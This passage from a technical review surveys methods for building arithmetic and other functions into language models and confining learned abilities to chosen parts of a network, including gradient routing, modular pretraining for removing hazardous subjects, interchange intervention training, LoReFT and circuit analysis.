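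As described, this baseline is one linear map applied at one layer. Such a map cannot multiply two numbers by itself, and Llama's later layers would still have to do most of the calculation. Replacing half of the state may also explain why accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 46.5%. LoRA normally adjusts the matrices inside the attention layers, and it can do better on arithmetic. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) used LoRA to train two newer models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on 12,800 examples of addition, subtraction and multiplication with numbers of up to six digits. The models reached 42% and 62% on six-digit problems. The two studies used different mixtures of problems, so the comparison only suggests that the first baseline was too weak.

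The chain-of-thought baseline was also handicapped, because its prompt contained no solved examples, only an instruction to explain the reasoning step by step. With this prompt, Llama made mistakes it rarely made when answering directly. It took the tens digit of 601 to be 1 and concluded that 601 + 106 is 717. In another addition, it kept adding zeros until it reached the ten-quintillions place and never gave an answer.

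### What the accuracy measures

Python does three-digit arithmetic without mistakes, so the scores measure how reliably the encoder reads the question and how reliably the later layers turn the decoder's output into the right token, not whether Llama became better at arithmetic.

At layer 17, the encoder misread 0.49% of the ones digits, 1.2% of the tens digits and 0.57% of the hundreds digits. It always identified the trained problem types correctly. If errors in different digits were independent, it would read all six digits correctly in 95.6% of questions, which happens to equal the score for multiplication. These error rates are averages over the problem types, but some types must be easier to read than others, because the score on bitwise XOR was 99.4%.

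Square modulo is harder to explain. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that its two steps make Llama's own computation harder to steer through a single decoder, and also mention reading errors. But for the program, x² mod y is no harder than multiplication. The same method reached 83% on this task in Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, so the task itself does not seem to be the problem. Across all ten problem types, the method raised the small model's average accuracy from 24.3% to 80.5%.

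Reading also turned out to depend on the set-up. In a thesis that extends the work, Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, varied the wording of the questions and cut the training set to 1,000 examples. For instance, the model might now see "Compute 31 squared modulo 7" or "31^2 mod 7". Dhanraj compared the linear encoder with a small four-layer transformer that reads the states of all the tokens:

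| | Llama alone | Linear encoder, layer 17 | Transformer encoder, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 30.7% | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| Multiplication | 4.8% | 23.8% | 100% |
| Square modulo | 8.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Addition (untrained) | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Wrong digits per three-digit number | – | 0.59 | 0.032 |

The two encoders have similar numbers of parameters, so size does not explain the difference. Both changes hurt the linear encoder at once, and Dhanraj found that it overfitted much less with 10,000 examples. Some of its errors on addition and division occurred because the safeguard misclassified the problem as one of its known types and ran the wrong program. The accuracies also seem to be based on few questions per type (4.8%, for example, is 1 in 21).

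Dhanraj and Eliasmith argue that because a linear encoder succeeds, Llama's hidden state at layer 17 must hold the two numbers and the operation in a fairly separate form. A linear map can rearrange information but cannot separate what the state has mixed together. Their conclusion about what the state contains is sound, but, as with any probe, the result does not show what Llama uses.

We learn even less about Llama from the better encoder. It reads all the tokens at layer 2, where the hidden state of the token "932" is still mostly the vector for that token. This is close to reading the text of the question, and the encoder uses its own attention layers to work out which number comes first. The thesis's gain in accuracy therefore came largely from relying less on what Llama had computed.

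A later version, *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026), reports the same two averages and adds experiments with four-digit and six-digit numbers. The transformer encoder remained much more robust than the linear one as the input grew longer.

### A calculator as the fair comparison

If the encoder essentially reads the question, the obvious alternative is a model that calls a calculator. The model writes an expression such as "932 * 152 % 1000", an external program pauses generation and inserts "664", and the model continues. The calculator isn't limited to three digits, and a user can see the exact expression it computed. The model can also use the result in its next call, so it can solve problems with many steps. It can still write the wrong expression, but for questions in a fixed format, writing the expression mostly means copying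 two numbers.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith do not make this comparison. Their system avoids the tokens a call would use, and its encoder and decoder have only about 0.2% as many parameters as Llama, but these advantages concern speed rather than accuracy.

In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) acknowledge that a model with an outside calculator can solve arithmetic of any complexity perfectly, but they give two reasons for building a calculator into the model. Calls to an outside tool slow the model down, because data has to move between the graphics processor and the main processor. Models also learn to use tools only after pretraining, so they cannot learn during pretraining to build on exact results. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system may not avoid the slowdown, because it also has to run Python in the middle of a forward pass.

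The Integrated Gated Calculator runs on the graphics processor, which avoids the transfer. Dietz and Klakow inserted it after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept Llama's weights fixed. A trained component uses attention to find the numbers and the operator and converts them into definite digits. The calculator, which has no trainable parts, then computes the result. Another trained component writes the result into the states of the answer's tokens, using a learned weight for each token that can fall to nearly zero when no arithmetic is needed.

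The model averaged 98 to 99% accuracy on a benchmark of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers of up to five digits. The researchers confirmed that the calculator was responsible by replacing it with a direct trainable connection between the two components, which left accuracy no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. With both the calculator and the connection, the model did worse than with the calculator alone, perhaps because the connection learned faster but generalised poorly.

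However, the calculator runs only once per question, as in Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system. Dietz and Klakow propose splitting longer calculations into separate examples, one per step. They suggest that a model pretrained with the calculator could learn to use it as a subroutine, but have not tested this.

### Arithmetic built into the weights

Sah's system uses a compiler to compute weights that perform addition, subtraction and multiplication, and adds them to an existing language model without any training examples. It needs neither Python nor a separate calculator module. On 1,200 six-digit problems, the two models that had reached 42% and 62% accuracy with LoRA reached 99.2% and 100% with the compiled weights. They also continued the surrounding sentence correctly after the result in 98 to 100% of cases, which the LoRA versions never did.

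Sah isolates the circuit by widening the residual stream, adding 1,140 coordinates in one model and 2,555 in the other. The circuit operates in these new coordinates, and the original weights still operate on the original ones. The models had no free space for the circuit because their hidden states vary along every direction. Clearing any subspace for it would therefore delete some information, although the loss could be small if the states vary little there.

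Exact arithmetic is difficult in a transformer partly because each layer rescales the hidden state before using it. The scale can differ more than 250-fold from one state to another, so a stored 7 might arrive as 0.7 in one place and 0.07 in another. The circuit handles this by storing a reference value r next to each number x. Rescaling by λ changes both, but not their ratio:

λx / λr = x / r

A set of neurons with thresholds spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale approximates this ratio closely enough to recover the right digit.

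Sah also tested a Python tool on the same problems. By Sah's own comparison, the tool leaves the model's language ability intact and adds no overhead to running it, whereas the compiled circuit adds about 16% in its standard form. The circuit is no more accurate than a calculator, but it needs no program outside the model, which matters if someone can only run the weights.

*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends the idea from arithmetic to a trained neural network by compiling the network's calculations into extra layers of a host model. The compiled network's output enters the host's context as ordinary tokens. The second network no longer has to run separately, but an outside program must still direct the process, and the study does not compare the resources this takes with those needed to use a tool.

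### Several operations in a row

The algebra itself can describe longer calculations. In one experiment in the thesis, Llama played the game of 24, in which a player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Dhanraj encoded each failed attempt as a nested vector. For example, 3 × 6 + 6 becomes

left ⊛ (left ⊛ 3 + operator ⊛ times + right ⊛ 6) + operator ⊛ plus + right ⊛ 6

The vector stays the same length however deeply the expression is nested, but the leftovers from unbinding grow with the nesting. A trained decoder wrote the sum of these vectors into layer 17 so that Llama could avoid repeating its earlier guesses. After training on about 200 problems, this system earned higher rewards than untrained Llama with ten attempts. That comparison does not separate the effect of the memory from the effect of training, and Dhanraj calls for more extensive tests. The vector is only a record, since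 no program runs the expression it contains.

Running the program would mean unbinding the inner expression, computing its value, 18, and binding that number in its place. *Attention as Binding* (2025) proposes a similar interpretation of transformers, in which attention unbinds variables and later layers rewrite and rebind their values. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) develops a version of Lisp from vector symbolic operations. This language can in principle express any computation, but it runs outside a language model.

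Other researchers have built transformers that execute whole programs. According to *Loom* (2026), one of them is a seven-layer network with only 36 numbers in each hidden state. It takes a program as input tokens and writes out a growing record of every step as the program runs. *Loom*'s own design stores the program in a state of fixed size and uses the same weights for every program. Both networks chain operations, but they were designed to do so, and neither has to produce a result that an existing language model can use.

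That last requirement makes an operator compositional, and a small change to Dhanraj and Eliasmith's experiment would test for it. The prompt could ask for 932 times 152 mod 1000, plus 7. The program would supply 664, and Llama, which adds three-digit numbers almost perfectly, would have to add 7 to get 671. Their decoder learned to make the later layers output the inserted number at once, so the edited model might well answer 664.

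## Training that confines a function to a chosen part of the model

Sah's compiler kept arithmetic separate from the rest of a language model by giving it its own coordinates. This works only for functions that someone can write as a program. Other researchers let the network learn the function from data but choose in advance which part will learn it, so they don't have to search for that part afterwards.

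### Gradient routing

Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss, which a backward pass computes from the output towards the input. For a value v inside the network, the gradient is a sum over the later values u that depend directly on v:

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each term by a number α that depends on the training example:

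∂L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵤᵥ (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 for a connection, the example cannot change any weights through it. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network processes the example, but only the chosen parts learn from it.

Their first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. The researchers routed the gradients for the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and those for 5 to 9 to the other 16, with a penalty on large values to help the halves specialise. They then trained a separate decoder that received only the second half. It could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for all the digits from 0 to 4, and 20 runs gave almost identical results. This separation does not arise by itself, since an autoencoder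 trained on only one group of digits can reconstruct the other group quite well.

Researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters so that one entry of its residual stream would represent California. In layers 6 to 18, they routed the gradients for predicting the word "California" to that entry alone. The entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed the gradients for those words. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

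Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the spread to related words. Once the chosen part contains a useful feature, that feature also helps to predict related text, so learning it again in the rest of the network would improve predictions less.

### Removing the chosen part

Absorption matters most when someone wants to delete an ability but can label only some of the relevant training data. The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added neurons to the model and routed certain words from stories about forests and trees to those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this method removed more of the ability than simply leaving out the labelled ones, because a model trained without the labelled stories still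 learned from the unlabelled ones. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data routed.

They then routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. These are the losses when predicting text, where lower is better:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
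|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 words | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deleting the neurons damaged the model's performance on general text slightly more than on biology. The researchers wanted the opposite, and saw it only after 32 steps of training on general text, which restored general performance almost completely. Performance on biology remained worse even after they retrained the model on two biology texts. The neurons therefore held something specific to biology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

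Deleting a part can also improve behaviour. The researchers trained an agent to walk to either of two kinds of square on a grid, then kept only the module for the kind they wanted. With labels for 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

### Missing labels and larger models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, traced part of the damage to where the original method blocks gradients. Blocking them at a neuron's output also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. Their version computes all gradients normally and then discards the updates to weights outside the chosen part. It has three rules:

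1. Labelled target text updates only the chosen part.
2. When the model reads text labelled as ordinary, the chosen part is switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
3. Unlabelled text updates everything.

To measure how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the network, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to one part of it. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Smaller models leaked more.

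They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Confining biology to one part of the model slowed the learning of other subjects by the equivalent of 5 to 6% of the training compute.

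The largest test is by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module for each restricted subject beside the main MLP in every layer:

output = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h)

Here E₁ is the main MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. The main MLP is always on. Text about a subject always updates that subject's module, but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. After training, setting a module's mᵢ to 0 removes its subject.

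They express what a model knows as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the model predicts virology texts as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a model with 800 million parameters, they confined virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With every text labelled, the results were close to those of five separate models trained on filtered data, which took five times as much compute to train. With labels for only half the training data, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

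Removal became more thorough, relative to an ordinary model, as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering showed the same trend, perhaps because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. The trend is less certain at the largest sizes, where the researchers trained only one model of each size.

When all the labels were available, training a model without the restricted subjects and then adding a LoRA module for each one worked about as well as gradient routing. The routed modules did better when the researchers switched on several at once. Knowledge of virology stayed the same with all four routed modules active, whereas the LoRA modules interfered with one another.

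This kind of combination is useful but weaker than composition. The test measures how well the model predicts texts on each subject separately, not whether it can use a fact from one module as input to a step in another. None of these language-model experiments tested whether confinement improves multistep reasoning.

### Training a network to respond to swaps

A more direct attempt to build a reasoning procedure into a network starts from the same swaps as DAS. DAS keeps the weights fixed and learns where a variable is. Interchange intervention training, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, fixes the place and trains the weights. For a variable V of an algorithm A and a chosen group of neurons H, the loss is

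loss(θ) = Σ CE(A(b; V ← V(s)), N(b; H ← H(s)))

As in DAS, b is the base input and s is the source input. N is the network and θ is its weights. The cross-entropy CE compares the algorithm's output after the swap with the network's. If the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example again computes "p and q", with true as 1 and false as 0:

H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

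H₂ = 0.05p + 0.50q

The network answers "true" when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1, which is right for all four inputs. In one swap, only q is true in the base and only p is true in the source. Swapping in the source's value of p should make the answer "true", but H₁ becomes 0.45 and H₂ stays at 0.50, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false". The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, an IIA of 81.25%. A single training step on this swap raised the largest weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly lowered the threshold, after which all 32 swaps worked.

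No input gives the state (0.45, 0.50). Such states are a reason to doubt some DAS results, but interchange intervention training deliberately includes them, so the network learns how to process them. After this training, a high IIA confirms that the training succeeded, but it isn't evidence that the network would have formed the same structure without it.

### What improved generalisation

In their main visual task, an image contains four handwritten digits. The digit in the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images showed some digits in corners where those digits never appeared during training. The researchers assigned each corner's digit to the part of an early layer directly above it.

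| Training | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Also naming the digit in each corner | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Also on images with exchanged corners | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| State swaps within the same corner | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| State swaps between any corners | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| State swaps between any corners, and naming digits | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The gain came from swaps between corners. Assigning each digit to a place was not enough, as the fourth row shows. The swaps added the information that a 2 in one corner is the same kind of thing as a 2 in another, and they exposed the later layers to digits in positions missing from the training images. Swapping corners in the images themselves produced nearly as large a gain without editing the hidden states.

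In a second task, closer to multistep reasoning, a network had to turn a command and a map into a series of moves. Geiger and colleagues assigned separate parts of its states to the target's size, colour and shape and to the remaining distances. For new combinations involving size, accuracy rose from 42% with ordinary training to 66% with swaps, and to 75% when the network also learned to predict the distances. For action sequences of a new length, accuracy rose from 6% with ordinary training to 10% with swaps and 26% with distance prediction added. So a prescribed structure can help a network combine familiar elements, although the network still failed on most of the longer sequences.

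In the third task, BERT judged the relation between two sentences. Training on recombined sentences produced perfect accuracy but a very low IIA, while training on swaps brought both close to 100%. A network can evidently solve this task without the proposed intermediate variable, so training on swaps gave BERT a known structure rather than higher accuracy.

The main drawback is that someone must supply an algorithm that gives the right output after every swap. This is feasible for puzzles with fixed rules, but no such algorithm exists for most questions people ask a language model. Software for the method is available, and *pyvene* (2024) demonstrates its use on layer 8 of GPT-2. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes.

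### Confining an edit with LoReFT

LoReFT needs no algorithm. Introduced in *ReFT* (2024), it freezes the model and learns an edit that can change a hidden state only within a small subspace:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so Rh gives the state's current coordinates in that subspace. The edit replaces them with new coordinates, Wh + b. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the right answers more likely.

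If h = (2, 1, 5) and R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then Rh = 2. With W = (1, 0, 0.5) and b = 1.5, the new coordinate is Wh + b = 2 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 6, and the edited state is (4.4, 4.2, 5). The swap with a second input at the start produced the same state, but here the 6 is computed from h, so a different h would usually give a different value.

The researchers compared LoReFT with LoRA on eight tests of common sense and four of arithmetic. GSM8K is one of the four.

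| Model | Method | Trained parameters, relative to the model | Common sense | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LoRA | 0.83% | 74.7% | 46.9% | 37.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | LoReFT | 0.03% | 80.2% | 42.6% | 26.0% |
| LLaMA 13B | LoRA | 0.67% | 80.5% | 51.1% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | LoReFT | 0.03% | 83.3% | 49.6% | 38.1% |

LoReFT was better at commonsense questions, which the model answers directly, and worse at arithmetic, where it writes a chain of thought. The researchers suggest that the edit loses influence as the text gets longer, because it changes only a few positions at the start and end of the prompt. They also suggest that the difficulty of the arithmetic problems plays a part. Length alone doesn't convincingly explain the result, because LoReFT beat LoRA at following general instructions, which also requires long answers. Arithmetic may need edits throughout the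 calculation, not just a few early ones.

LoReFT also confines the edit more than the function. Training can put anything into the subspace that raises the probability of the right answer, and the model's later layers may perform most of the computation. The paper acknowledges that the edits may create new causal pathways or strengthen existing ones. *HEFT* (2025) mentions a later variant, CS-ReFT, designed to reduce interference between skills when a model has to learn several.

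### Separation that nobody imposed

Constraining training is worthwhile only if ordinary training leaves functions too entangled to isolate. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) examined whether it does, using a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained to perform ten string-editing operations. These included copying, reversing and repeating a string, and "echo", which repeats only the last symbol.

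For each operation they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of neuron activations that suffices for the task. They learned a mask m with an entry for every activation z:

z′ = m ∘ z + (1 − m) ∘ z̄

An activation keeps its value where the mask m is 1 and takes its average value z̄ where m is 0. Training rewards masks that preserve the model's output and penalises the number of activations kept. The share of activations the circuits needed ranged from 13% for copying to 39% for swapping the order of two strings.

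Circuits for related operations overlapped. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols each used about 16% of the activations. They shared 42% of the activations used by either one, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 9%. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat a string.

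The researchers then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either:

| Circuit | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both merged | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The merged circuit gained the ability to echo but almost entirely lost the ability to reverse. Echo turns A B C into A B C C, whereas repeating and then reversing would give C B A C B A, so the circuit was not applying one operation after the other. The full model could already echo perfectly, so merging may have restored enough of it for this ability to reappear. Adding an equal number of random activations to the repeat circuit would help test this.

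*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) found a cleaner separation in a smaller transformer, with two encoder and two decoder layers. Each prompt defines symbols and a function by example. For instance, a prompt might define B as blue, D as pink and A as red, and show that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model then has to work out that "A S B" gives "blue red blue". It answered 94% of 2,000 new prompts correctly.

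The researchers traced the calculation through individual attention heads:

1. **Unbind.** In the example, pink belongs to the third symbol and blue to the first, so the function's pattern is third, first, third.
2. **Rebind.** In the question, the first symbol is A, or red, and the third is B, or blue.
3. **Produce.** The model follows the pattern with the new colours.

The model represents a symbol's position separately from its identity, much like the roles and fillers that McCoy and colleagues found in language models. This account let Tang and colleagues change the output predictably by editing the activations. Unlike a function vector, the circuit contains no general representation of what "S" means. It takes the pattern from the example and applies it to whatever symbols are in the question.

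Nobody had assigned these steps to particular heads. The training prompts kept changing the combination of symbols and functions, so memorising whole combinations was useless, and this probably encouraged the separation. But some steps had partial backups in other heads, and finding the circuit took a detailed analysis of a very small model. Assigning the steps to chosen locations before training would have saved much of that work.

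### Learning to combine skills by reinforcement

If the aim is only better multistep reasoning, training on multistep problems may be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One was trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences of operations in which each step used the result of the last. Both were trained for the same number of training steps and rewarded only for a correct final answer.

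Training on single operations often improved those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest in tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. In those tasks, the model trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly, but its performance on the full task soon fell to nearly zero as problems got longer. Two other models showed the same asymmetry on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

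Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. If ε is the error rate on single operations, the probability of failing a task with T steps is at most

C · ε

where C measures how well the single operations cover the situations that arise during the longer task. It is at least T when the model can reach every step without an earlier mistake. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the bound is therefore 30% at best. It is weaker if the task leads to situations that were rare in training, such as switching from insertion to deletion. Branching tasks can also require choices that never arise with single operations, so even perfect practice on those guarantees nothing.

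Learning single skills still matters. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that learned the separate skills from examples before practising combined tasks by reinforcement learning did better than models whose initial examples were already combined tasks. Once they had learned the skills, the models began generalising with less than a tenth of the combined data. This fits the finding by He and colleagues, since the models in both studies needed some practice at combining skills.

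Reinforcement learning requires answers that a program can check, but it does not require labels for intermediate variables or a decision about where to put them. There is stronger evidence that it improves multistep accuracy in language models than there is for any of the methods that assign a location. However, it does not produce a part that someone can inspect or switch off. He and colleagues scored only final answers, so their results do not show whether the models separated insertion from deletion internally. The gains were also modest on tasks that required skills the models had not practised.
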